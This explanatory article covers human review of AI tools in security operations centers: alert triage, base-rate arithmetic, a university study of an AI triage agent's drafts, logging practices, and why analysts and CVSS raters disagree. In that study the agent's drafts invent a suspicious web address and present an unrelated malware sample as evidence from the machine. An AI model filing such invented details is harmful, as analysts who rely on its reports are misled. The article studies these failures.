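# Human review of AI security tools: checking findings, handling analyst disagreement and displaying confidence

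## AI security tools and the people who check them

In human review of AI security tools, people check what machine-learning systems conclude about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Security teams use these systems to pick out suspicious activity, judge alerts from other detection software, and search programs for flaws that an attacker could exploit. The systems flag some harmless activity and miss some real intrusions, so many organisations want a person to look at a finding before anything important depends on it. A finding is any output the tool offers for review, such as a judgement on an alert, a drafted report or a suspected flaw.

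Much of this checking happens in a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to signs of attack. The baseline SOC in SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) has ten full-time staff and works around the clock. SOC analysts, who investigate alerts and decide what they mean, usually work in tiers. Tier 1 triages each alert as it arrives, either closing it, looking further, or passing it to someone more senior. Tier 2 investigates the cases that tier 1 passes up. Larger teams add a tier 3, which handles the worst incidents and looks for intruders that no alert has revealed.

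### One alert, from log entry to closed ticket

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work first-hand. Two of the researchers took jobs as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university. Over about fourteen months, the team built the SOC an AI agent, a language model that can call other software step by step, and named it the Companion. One kind of alert that came up repeatedly in their tickets illustrates the whole route an alert takes.

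A device on the campus network opens an encrypted connection. Monitoring software logs the destination's hostname, which is readable in the first exchange. The hostname fits the default pattern for a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. Intruders can use a tunnel to keep access to a network, so a detection rule looks for this pattern. The match triggers an alert, and a ticket is added to the tier 1 queue.

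To judge it, an analyst needs context from several other systems. The central one is the SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. Working by hand, the analyst looks up the outside address in reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, checks which device held that internal address at the time, and finds the device's registered owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it on the judgement itself.

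The Companion does the lookups. After the analyst enters the ticket number, the model repeatedly identifies what information is still missing and calls a tool to fetch it. Every tool is read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but can't change anything on the network. The analyst then receives a draft report with an assessment, a recommendation and screenshots of the pages the lookups returned.

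The Companion's draft verdict was "uncertain" on fifteen of these tunnel tickets, and analysts closed them as benign. Each alert looked odd on its own, but the analysts knew that students on this network run their own devices and that it is ordinary for a student to set up a tunnel. No system the agent could query held this information. These alerts are benign triggers, meaning that they correctly matched their rule but have a legitimate explanation. The analyst corrects the draft where necessary, files the report under their own name and closes the ticket.

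Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools monitor individual machines and also raise alerts. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run predefined playbooks once a person or program has judged an alert to be serious. These playbooks take actions such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a password.

### What the tools hand to a person

The Companion is an alert-triage agent that gives the reviewer a verdict with a report. The reviewer can check whether a lookup returned each stated fact and whether the verdict follows from those facts. A good report makes these checks quick, but a fluent report with an invented detail makes them harder because the invented detail reads just like the real ones.

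A detector often gives the analyst only a single score. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, developed a simple score for the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They ranked every type of alert by rarity, then added up the ranks of the different types that one machine triggered in one day, so a machine with an unusual combination of rare alerts scores high. All three successful attacks on which they could test the score were outliers, which is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show how often it would miss an attack. An analyst who receives such a score has to know how high it must be to warrant investigation, then work out why the machine scored as it did. The score is not a probability of attack unless someone has calibrated it against outcomes.

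Vulnerability finders examine a program's code or behaviour and report a suspected flaw, its location and its severity, commonly on the zero-to-ten scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. There may be no intrusion to trace or log to consult. The reviewer reads the code, tries to trigger the flaw in a test copy, and checks whether an attacker could reach it in the way the organisation runs the program. A real flaw can still deserve low priority if attackers cannot reach it, so the reviewer has to judge its severity separately from whether it exists.

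### When the person steps in

People can control the same tool in very different ways. With approval before action, the tool proposes an action and nothing happens until a person agrees. With supervision, the tool acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. With review afterwards, a person examines the action only once it is complete, and can at best undo the damage and correct the rule.

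Gartner, a market-research firm, uses "human in the loop" where each action requires approval and "human on the loop" where oversight is strategic rather than tactical, according to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026). The second phrase could describe an analyst ready to stop the tool at any moment or a manager who reads a monthly summary, so anyone setting up a review should find out which is meant. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer scale of five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, with the level depending on the complexity and risk of the task.

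The Illinois SOC shows what can go wrong when people review automated actions only afterwards. From 2020 it ran a router that automatically blocked the addresses behind certain alerts. Its designers meant it to be conservative, acting only on high-confidence patterns. Between December 2020 and July 2022 it handled 6.5 million alerts, 44.9% of the total, without an analyst. When Yang and colleagues later went through the alert categories with two of the SOC's analysts, they found that about two in five of those automatically handled alerts were benign triggers. Known sources of benign triggers included outside security firms that the SOC was working with to test its defences. Wrongly blocking a scanner does little harm, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the system concerned and disrupt a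 service that people depend on.

Closing an alert is also an action, although users wouldn't notice it. A team might insist on approving every blocked address but still let the tool close any alert it judges benign. If one of those alerts was a real attack, no person reviews it. In a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, 57% of respondents required a person to review every AI decision before an alert closed. For responses to an attack, 44% let the tool recommend actions for a person to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions itself, 13% also allowed medium-risk actions, and 13% limited it to read-only triage. None allowed full, unsupervised autonomy. *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that another vendor, Strike48, found 30% of teams allowing "high or full" autonomy. The surveys may not conflict, because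 that figure combines two levels. Neither survey measured how carefully people checked before approving. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can turn approval into a formality.

### How widely teams use AI

Estimates of AI use for 2026 vary widely with the question asked. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools of some kind, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. The security vendor Horizon3.ai sponsored that survey. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) reports that 57% of organisations with a SOC use AI. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports that 40% of Prophet's sample of 250 used AI in daily SOC work and 56% were still evaluating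 or piloting it. Vendors also paid for the research behind the Crogl and Prophet figures.

Strike48 reports the steepest rise, from 36% in May to 74% in its second survey of the year. The comparison is weak because *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) covered only 100 security leaders, against 534 respondents in the later survey, and its 36% referred to agents in production for a single use case. Adoption rates are also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn* reports that Vectra AI found 95% of 1,450 security professionals using AI agents or assistants to some degree, but AI handled an average of only 17% of the workload. It seems safe to conclude that most SOCs now use some AI and that far fewer have settled who checks it and how.

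### Precision, recall and the base rate

The chance that a flagged alert comes from an attack depends on the tool's error rates and, more than most people expect, on how rare attacks are. For example, a team might receive 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from attacks. Its AI tool flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the other alerts.

| | Attack | Not an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
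| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The 9 flagged attacks are true positives, and the 100 or so harmless alerts that were also flagged are false positives. The missed attack is a false negative, and the remaining 9,890 alerts are true negatives. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, here 9 out of 109, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of all alerts that are attacks, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

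Someone who hears that the tool has a false-positive rate of 1% may suppose that one flag in a hundred is wrong. In fact eleven in twelve are. The 1% applies to the harmless alerts, and there are 999 of those for every attack. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

With the team's numbers, precision is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8.3%. Perfect recall would raise it only to about 9%, or 10 real attacks among 110 flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. Accuracy, the share of all alerts judged correctly, is useless as a guide here because the tool scores 99.0%, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

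A tool with 8% precision may still save analysts time. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, allows ten minutes per alert. At that rate, reviewing all 10,000 alerts would take 208 analysts an eight-hour shift, while reviewing the 109 flagged ones would take two or three. But respondents to Prophet's survey put an average investigation at 75 minutes. At that rate, the 109 flagged alerts would take 17 analysts, most of whom would spend the shift on false alarms. The one missed attack would still be among some 9,900 unflagged alerts that nobody has a reason to open.

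Yang and colleagues counted an average of about 134,000 network alerts a day at the real SOC in Illinois between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 24,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. Other detection systems in the same SOC raised alerts that the researchers could not see. They sorted 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause. Benign triggers caused 49% and failed attack attempts 27%, while another 24% had unknown causes. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or about 0.01%, a tenth of the hypothetical team's base rate. On these alerts, the hypothetical tool would raise roughly 250 false flags a day and have a precision of about 0.7%.

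Even this makes attacks look more common than they were. The compromise of a database server in November 2021 produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13. Each attack lasted one day. On the other 575 days, every flag would have been false as far as anyone knows, though the unexplained alerts could include attacks that the SOC missed.

The base rate also depends on how an attack is defined. Yang and colleagues counted only successful compromises as "true attacks". If failed attempts also counted, the base rate would rise from 0.01% to 27%, and the same tool's precision would rise above 95%, provided it caught attempts as reliably as successes. Two vendors' precision figures therefore can't be compared without knowing what each vendor counted as a hit. Analysts also disagree about what "false positive" means.

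The 90% recall figure covers only attacks that raised an alert. The Illinois researchers could compare alerts with incident reports for 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In 4 of them, the network alerts did not reveal the attack, so an analyst could have reviewed every verdict on those alerts without finding the intruder. Account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools detected the rest.

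## Observing how analysts already review AI findings

Before a team changes how it reviews AI findings, it should find out how its analysts review them now. Written procedures are a poor guide because analysts rely on a lot of undocumented knowledge. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which researchers took jobs in SOCs for this reason. By doing the analysts' work, they learned about problems that the analysts had not always recognised.

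Banstola and colleagues used this method during their fourteen months in the university SOC. They also kept records that let them compare the Companion's drafts with what each analyst filed.

### What the researchers recorded

From 29 April 2026, analysts other than the researchers could choose to use the Companion on live tickets. The SOC's managers limited access to people with at least six months' experience, to reduce the chance that someone would miss a mistake in a draft. The researchers studied the 108 tickets that analysts ran through the tool up to 31 July. Six analysts used it, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets, so the results mostly describe those three.

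Each ticket had two records. The Companion's log held the draft, every lookup with its raw response, and every message from the analyst. The ticketing system held the report that the analyst signed. For each pair of records, the researchers marked whether each of 30 codes applied, such as "text truncated" or "analyst added own screenshots". Two of them coded 30 tickets separately, compared results and tightened the definitions. They then coded the other 78 separately and agreed on 2,322 of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions, so a third coder would probably have counted much the same edits. The codes don't measure whether the analysts' verdicts were right.

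The researchers also gave each ticket a "draft reuse" score, which measures how similar the wording of the filed report is to the draft. Tickets where analysts ignored the draft and wrote their own report still scored about 50%, because both texts contained the same addresses and machine names. The median was 96.7%. Of the 108 tickets, 59 scored at least 95% and 28 scored below 75%. Analysts usually kept the draft nearly whole or wrote their own report, and seldom edited a draft heavily.

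### Keeping the text and changing the judgement

Analysts reused the draft's text, in whole or in part, on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). A team that tracked only text reuse would have overestimated how often its analysts accepted the draft's conclusions.

The most common partial edit, which explains much of the gap, was to paste in the draft almost unchanged and alter only the recommendation. Analysts did this on 20 tickets. Across all tickets, they removed a proposed action 34 times and filed a report that recommended none. The researchers saw no analyst add an action or choose a stronger one. Removing an action did not always mean the analyst disagreed. On two tickets, the analyst agreed that the activity was malicious but had nothing left to recommend, because someone had already disabled the account or the traffic had failed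 to get through.

The counts that Banstola and colleagues report give the following comparison of verdicts.

| Draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one. Since real attacks are rare, this pattern could come from experienced analysts correcting an over-cautious tool, but it could also come from analysts trying to clear a queue.

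In the first row, the analyst agreed with all 38 draft verdicts of benign. Those alerts may all have been harmless, but if one was a real attack, the analyst missed it. A team that finds the same pattern in its own records should have someone reinvestigate a sample of those tickets without seeing the draft.

Text reuse also depends on presentation. Analysts could rewrite the Companion's system prompt, the standing instructions that set its workflow and report layout. Median reuse was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that ran under an analyst's own prompt, compared with 69.8% on the 38 that ran under the original default. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts trust a tool more when they have shaped it. That may be true, but keen users were probably also the most likely to write prompts. The researchers' revised default changed only the layout, yet median reuse on its 15 tickets was 94.2%.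 Reuse therefore seems able to rise substantially without any improvement in the investigation.

### Uncertain drafts and deleted doubts

The analysts contributed most on the 40 uncertain drafts. They closed 26 as benign, including the 15 Cloudflare tunnel alerts. Banstola and colleagues attribute the tool's uncertainty about the tunnels to missing information about how common they were on this campus. This explanation is convincing for the tunnels, but the analysts might have closed the other 11 drafts for quite different reasons.

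On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the draft's statement of uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. These are almost certainly the same 26 tickets, since the numbers match and the code applies only to tickets closed as benign. The researchers take them as evidence that the tool was useful even when it reached no conclusion, because analysts kept its evidence and made the decision themselves. Median reuse stayed at 96.4% when exactly one of the two verdicts, the draft's or the analyst's, was uncertain.

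Deleting the doubt is reasonable if the analyst knows something that settles the case, but it can cause trouble later. A colleague who investigates the same machine a month later and finds a report calling the earlier alert benign can't tell whether the lookups cleared the machine, the analyst recognised the device, or the analyst preferred a firm answer. One extra sentence would make the reason clear, such as "Lookups inconclusive; closed because the owner is a student and tunnels are common on this network." That sentence also records local knowledge that the team could add to the tool's instructions.

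### Seven outright conflicts

On seven tickets, the draft verdict was malicious but the analyst closed the alert as benign. Analysts discarded much of the draft text on these tickets, and median reuse fell to 67.9%.

The researchers call one of the seven a clear error by the tool. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their public internet address. A detection rule flags such visits because some data-stealing malware uses these sites to report a victim's location. As background, the alert linked to a page about one sample of that malware on VirusTotal, a service that collects scan results for files and addresses. Nothing connected the sample to this machine, and the draft stated that a search for matching activity there had found nothing. The draft still named the malware and presented the sample as though it had been on the machine. A reviewer can catch this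 kind of mistake by asking, for each piece of evidence, whether it came from the affected machine or from the alert's reference material.

The researchers classed the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when its traffic matched a rule for malicious activity. In four of these, the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic, which came from addresses at large cloud providers. The analysts closed the alerts as benign because nothing had got through. The Illinois researchers would probably have counted the same events as failed attack attempts, so part of the conflict may come from different definitions of "benign".

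Another mistake did not show up in the verdicts. On a tunnel ticket, the draft listed a web address as suspicious, although neither the alert nor any lookup contained it. The invented address had the form that the rule looks for. The analyst found the mistake by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues cite this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant. One catch is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often analysts would notice an invented detail. They sent the Companion follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

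### What changed with screenshots

At first the Companion presented its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were reluctant to use it. One insisted on repeating every query by hand, which removed most of the point of having the tool. Analysts told the researchers that they always attached screenshots from sources such as VirusTotal to their own reports.

The researchers therefore added a browser that opened the page behind each lookup and took a screenshot of it. The language model wrote the report but could not produce the screenshots. An analyst could now confirm, without rerunning the query, that a source had returned a result.

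The first ticket with these screenshots dates from 28 May. Analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in the four weeks before that date and 105 in the nine weeks after. Median reuse was 50.0% on the three early tickets and 96.7% on the later ones. Analysts kept at least some of the captured screenshots on 95 of the later tickets.

Three tickets are too few to show that the screenshots caused the rise in reuse. Two of them scored about 50% and the third nearly 100%, but about a quarter of the later tickets also scored below 75%. If that rate had applied all along, two or more of three tickets would score that low about 15% of the time. The three may also have been unusual cases, or first attempts by people still learning the tool. Banstola and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

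The growth in use is somewhat better evidence. The Companion handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four of the fifteen weeks the researchers tracked. But over the same period analysts also gained practice and wrote their own prompts, the researchers introduced the new report layout in July, and the share rose and fell depending on who was on shift. The most persuasive evidence is the reasons analysts gave for not using the text and their readiness to file the images once they had them.

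A genuine screenshot doesn't necessarily confirm a finding. In the malware case, a screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have described a file that nobody had found on the machine.

### How far the results reach

The study's main limitation is that nobody independently checked whether the analysts' or the Companion's answers were right. The analysts had read the draft before they reached a verdict, so their verdicts can't be used to test its accuracy. When an analyst and the Companion agreed, both may have been wrong. Banstola and colleagues suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets.

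Analysts also chose which tickets to bring to the tool. They may have picked those they expected it to handle well and handled the unusual ones themselves, in which case the 91% would be too high for the whole queue. The tool changed during the study, and the people who built it also interpreted the results. The study took place at one university, where most analysts are students working part-time. A bank or a hospital would have different alerts and might tolerate less risk.

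The time savings are uncertain too. The researchers estimate that the three main users saved 30% to 50% of their time, but no system recorded when analysts started a ticket without the Companion, so the estimate relies on the analysts' own guesses about manual work. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes with the tool and guessed about 15 by hand. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes with the tool and had estimated 8 by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one.

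An earlier pilot shows how the order of attempts can distort such comparisons. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes eight tickets that were each worked once by hand and once with the Companion, alternating which came first. It reports an average time saving of about 40%. When the manual attempt came first, the Companion attempt took 56% less time in total. When the Companion came first, it took only 4% less time than the manual attempt that followed, because the researcher already knew the case by then. First attempts alone took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the Companion, on four different tickets each. That saving is plausible, but a test of eight tickets by the tool's own developers can't establish its size.

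### Do analysts keep the decision?

The observational studies can't properly test the common claim that SOC analysts use AI for help but make the decisions themselves. A proper test requires knowing what the analyst would have decided without the tool, what the tool offered, and what the analyst finally decided, and none of the studies has all three.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) concludes that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and retain full authority over decisions. The study examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, often in the form "what does this do?" Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

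The 4% figure does not establish that conclusion. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Analysts may have avoided asking for verdicts because the model lacked the information to give a good one. The figure also counts only the verdicts that analysts requested. According to Singh and colleagues, answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next, so an analyst who asked for an explanation could also receive an opinion. The researchers did not code the answers systematically, and they had no data on how the investigations ended. Their study is a good record of what analysts asked an early chatbot, but it is dated, since tools such as the Companion now query a SOC's own systems and offer a verdict on every ticket.

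In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts that practitioners wrote about these tools between December 2022 and September 2025. Most posters who discussed autonomy thought the tools still needed close supervision, and 55 of the 58 opinions on reliability were negative. People who described tools they already used mentioned scripts and queries (28%) or reports (26%) more often than triage and incident response (18%). They apparently preferred tasks with results they could easily check.

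Some posters had nevertheless handed decisions over to AI. One described a team whose model assessed noisy, low-impact alerts and passed only the outliers to a person. Five posts described fully autonomous handling of routine work, and in one of them a self-described security chief had a system that could isolate machines and disable accounts. Posters also differed widely on how much work checking took. One reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another complained that the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Nath and colleagues could not verify anyone's job or observe their work, and they note that Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues. The posts show that practice varies, but the five out of 892 that described full autonomy can't be used to estimate how common it is.

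The university study looks more directly at analysts' decisions. Analysts kept formal authority, since the Companion could not close a ticket or change any system, and they used it to change the verdict on 36 tickets. On 51 tickets they added at least one screenshot of their own, which suggests that they often went back to the sources. It is unknown how they reached the 72 verdicts that matched the draft, because the final verdict is the same whether an analyst investigated or only skimmed before agreeing.

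A control group shows what similar analysts decide without the tool. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) compared analysts who had an AI agent with a control group on emails that users had reported as phishing. Analysts with the agent were just as diligent about emails the agent judged malicious but less diligent about those it judged harmless, and they agreed with the harmless verdicts much more often than the control group did. So they largely left the decision to the agent when it judged an email harmless, which fits the 38 unchallenged benign drafts at the university.

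The researchers conclude that showing analysts the emails the agent judged harmless has little benefit and that the agent should resolve them itself. If analysts hardly check those emails, their review adds little protection, but their agreement with the agent is also no evidence that it was right. A team would need to know how often the agent's harmless verdicts are wrong before removing human review.

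### What to log in one's own team

A team can collect better data than most of these studies had by deciding what to record before the review begins. Six kinds of record cover the main gaps.

| What to log | How to record it | What it helps the team find out |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Save the tool's first version, with the model, the prompt version and the raw lookup results | Whether a claim in the report came from a source |
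| Edits | Save the filed report and mark changes to evidence, stated uncertainty and recommended action separately | Whether analysts keep the text but reject the judgement |
| Verdict change | Store the tool's verdict and the analyst's in the same categories | Which verdicts analysts change, and in which direction |
| Reason | Offer a short list of reasons and a line for free text | Whether the tool made a mistake or lacked local knowledge |
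| Time | Record when the analyst starts, pauses and closes every ticket, including those done without the tool | Whether the tool saves time on comparable work |
| Evidence opened | Record which results the analyst opened before deciding, and any extra lookups | Whether agreement followed any visible checking |

The university tickets suggest a workable list of reasons: the analyst knew something local, found further evidence, read the same evidence differently, spotted an error in the draft, or saw that someone had already dealt with the problem. Asking for a reason only when the analyst overrules the tool makes disagreeing slower than agreeing, which gives busy analysts a reason to agree. Asking about a random sample of agreed verdicts too spreads the extra work and provides information about the kind of ticket that Banstola and colleagues could not interpret.

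The record of which evidence an analyst opened is the one most likely to be missing, and it is not among the data sources the researchers list. It is also easy to read too much into this record, because an analyst can open a page without reading it or recognise a familiar alert without opening anything. A long run of benign verdicts with no evidence opened is a reason to reinvestigate some of those tickets, but not enough to accuse anyone of carelessness.

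The log should also include tickets where analysts chose not to use the tool. Without them, the team can't tell whether the tool works well or whether analysts give it only the easy cases. Two people should code the first 30 or so tickets separately, as the university researchers did, because the definitions will need revising.

Analysts will behave differently if they think the log is used to grade them. At the university, only the research team, not the SOC's managers, could read the Companion's logs. A team that studies itself may not be able to keep the logs so separate, but it can decide who sees individual records, give managers only totals, and explain this to the analysts before logging starts.

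## Finding out why analysts disagree

A log of verdicts can show that two analysts closed similar alerts differently, but it rarely shows why. The remedy depends on the cause. An analyst who has never seen the network plan needs access to it rather than training, but that access won't settle a disagreement over what "benign" means. Five causes recur in research on SOC analysts and on people who rate vulnerabilities.

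| Cause | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear categories | Analysts describe the same event but choose different labels | Ask each of them to say what happened without using the label |
| Missing local knowledge | One analyst knows a fact that the other had no way to look up | Tell the other analyst and ask for a new verdict |
| Unequal use of available information | The deciding fact was in a system that both could open | Compare the evidence that each of them opened |
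| Different views of the cost of error | Analysts agree on the facts and the likelihood of an attack but not on what to do | Ask how likely an attack would have to be before they would escalate |
| Inconsistency over time | One analyst gives the same case different verdicts | Present an old case again, with the original evidence and no verdict |

It helps to check for the causes in roughly this order, because a disagreement about words or facts can easily look like a disagreement about risk.

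### Different meanings of "false positive"

Yang and colleagues define four categories of alert, which three questions can separate.

| Category | Did the alert identify the event correctly? | Was someone attacking? | Did the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack attempt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benign trigger | Yes | No | – |
| False positive | No | No | – |

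At the Illinois SOC, an analyst who uses "false positive" for any alert that needs no action might apply it to both the attack attempts (27% of alerts) and the benign triggers (49%). A colleague using the definitions above would apply it to neither. The two could agree about what happened in every case and still report very different false-positive rates.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found this ambiguity when they interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms at one SOC were false positives. Other interviewees distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from benign triggers, such as a correct warning about an outdated version of Java that an organisation has chosen to keep. The researchers conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This is plausible given the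 Illinois figures, but it relies on practitioners' impressions, not a count of alerts.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) defines a false positive more broadly, as any legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, which would seem to include many benign triggers. Even so, 15 of the 18 interviewees said false positives were not a major issue. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. These results may not conflict, since a SOC can receive many false positives and still cope with them. All 18 interviewees in the 2019 study adjusted their detection systems by hand to reduce false positives, and one manager said the team was good at it. Both samples were small, and neither was random.

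A team can avoid much of this confusion by recording an answer to each of the three questions instead of a single label. Two analysts who record that an attack was correctly identified and that it failed are in agreement, even if they would have labelled it differently. This might have resolved some of the university study's judgement calls about blocked traffic.

### Unclear terms in severity scores

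People who rate vulnerabilities have similar trouble with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula converts them into the severity score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four security problems each under version 3.1. The researchers concentrated on three metrics that experienced raters had found difficult, and participants disagreed on all three.

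Attack Vector records where an attacker can attack from. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that could be exploited with a specially made PDF, about 60% of raters chose "local", the answer in the official guidance, because the flaw is in a program on the victim's computer. The other 40% chose "network", and one pointed out that the file comes from the network. For a similar flaw in Google Chrome, the official answer is "network", and about 30% of raters chose "local".

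User Interaction records whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part. The researchers tested it with cross-site scripting, an attack that runs a malicious script in the victim's browser. When the victim had to click a malicious link, 76% of raters said the attack required interaction. When the script was stored on a web page and ran for every visitor, only 58% did. Under the official guidance, visiting the page counts as interaction, so both attacks require it.

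Scope, which records whether a flaw in one component can harm resources beyond that component's security boundary, caused the most trouble. One rater wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". Raters split about 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers examined Scope.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often raters matched the official answers. Raters who consulted the guidance while rating did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it. Together, the personal factors the researchers measured explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. That suggests the main problem is the scale and its documentation, although raters in the survey also had less information about each flaw than they usually would at work.

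Raters sometimes choose a metric's value to get the score they want. One admitted choosing "physical" as the Attack Vector for a minor weakness because it would force the score down to "low". Raters who appear to disagree about where an attack comes from may therefore disagree about how serious it is.

### Facts that only some analysts know

Some alerts make sense only to people who know the organisation. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sold "drop tables", apparently tables with fold-down sides. "Drop table" is also a database command, and a detection rule flagged it as a sign of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. Every sale therefore triggered an alert. An analyst who knows what the customer sells can close such an alert immediately, while a new colleague might reasonably investigate it.

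Even experienced analysts can lack the relevant fact. Another interviewee's SOC saw a surge in an unusual kind of network traffic and asked the networking team, who sat next to them but did not know what it was. The cause was a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about. In outsourced SOCs, which monitor other organisations' networks for a fee, the customer decides how much to share. Some customers' network diagrams are classified, so analysts without the right clearance cannot see them. In Kokulu and colleagues' interviews, the most common complaint was poor visibility of devices and networks, which 71% of analysts and 60% of managers raised.

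Yang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying benign triggers depends heavily on knowing the SOC's alerts and the organisation around it. An outside expert may therefore do worse on these cases than a junior analyst who knows the network. This matters when a team chooses who will provide reference verdicts, the verdicts it treats as correct when scoring a tool or a person.

### Facts that everyone could have looked up

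Analysts also miss facts that are available to them. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, ran an exercise with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge whether each of six cases, taken from their own SOC's alerts some weeks earlier, was a true or false alarm and to write down why. They had their usual tools and access rights but couldn't use AI or talk to each other.

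The researchers had checked each reference verdict against incident records and the SOC's asset database, which lists its machines and what they do. Three reviewers then judged whether the written explanations were valid.

| Case | Reference verdict | Correct verdicts out of 12 | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| 2. Permitted developer traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
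| 3. Blocked connection to an attacker's control server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| 4. Windows connectivity checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| 5. Repeated transmissions from a Wi-Fi device | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| 6. Quarantined PowerShell script | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

Of the 72 answers, 60 had the correct verdict, but only 22 had both a correct verdict and a valid explanation. In another 35, the verdict was correct but the explanation was wrong or vague, and 3 correct verdicts had no explanation. The remaining 12 answers consisted of 9 wrong verdicts and 3 blanks. (The valid explanations in the case-by-case table add up to 23, so the paper seems to contain a small counting error.)

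With only two possible verdicts, a person who guesses will be right about half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the analyst understood the case. In Case 2, the clearest example, eleven analysts correctly called the alarm false, but only one identified the reason, a firewall rule that expressly allowed developers' tests. Another analyst explained the traffic as a download of Ubuntu, an operating system. That explanation supported the opposite verdict, because this SOC is supposed to treat such downloads as true alarms, since they can conceal malicious activity.

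Participants often complained of missing information, but the researchers found that nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. The three best performers compared these sources and searched for related events. One of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes and was very confident, but had not checked details such as addresses and domains. More experienced or more confident participants did not reliably give better explanations, though a group of 12 is too small to rule out a relationship.

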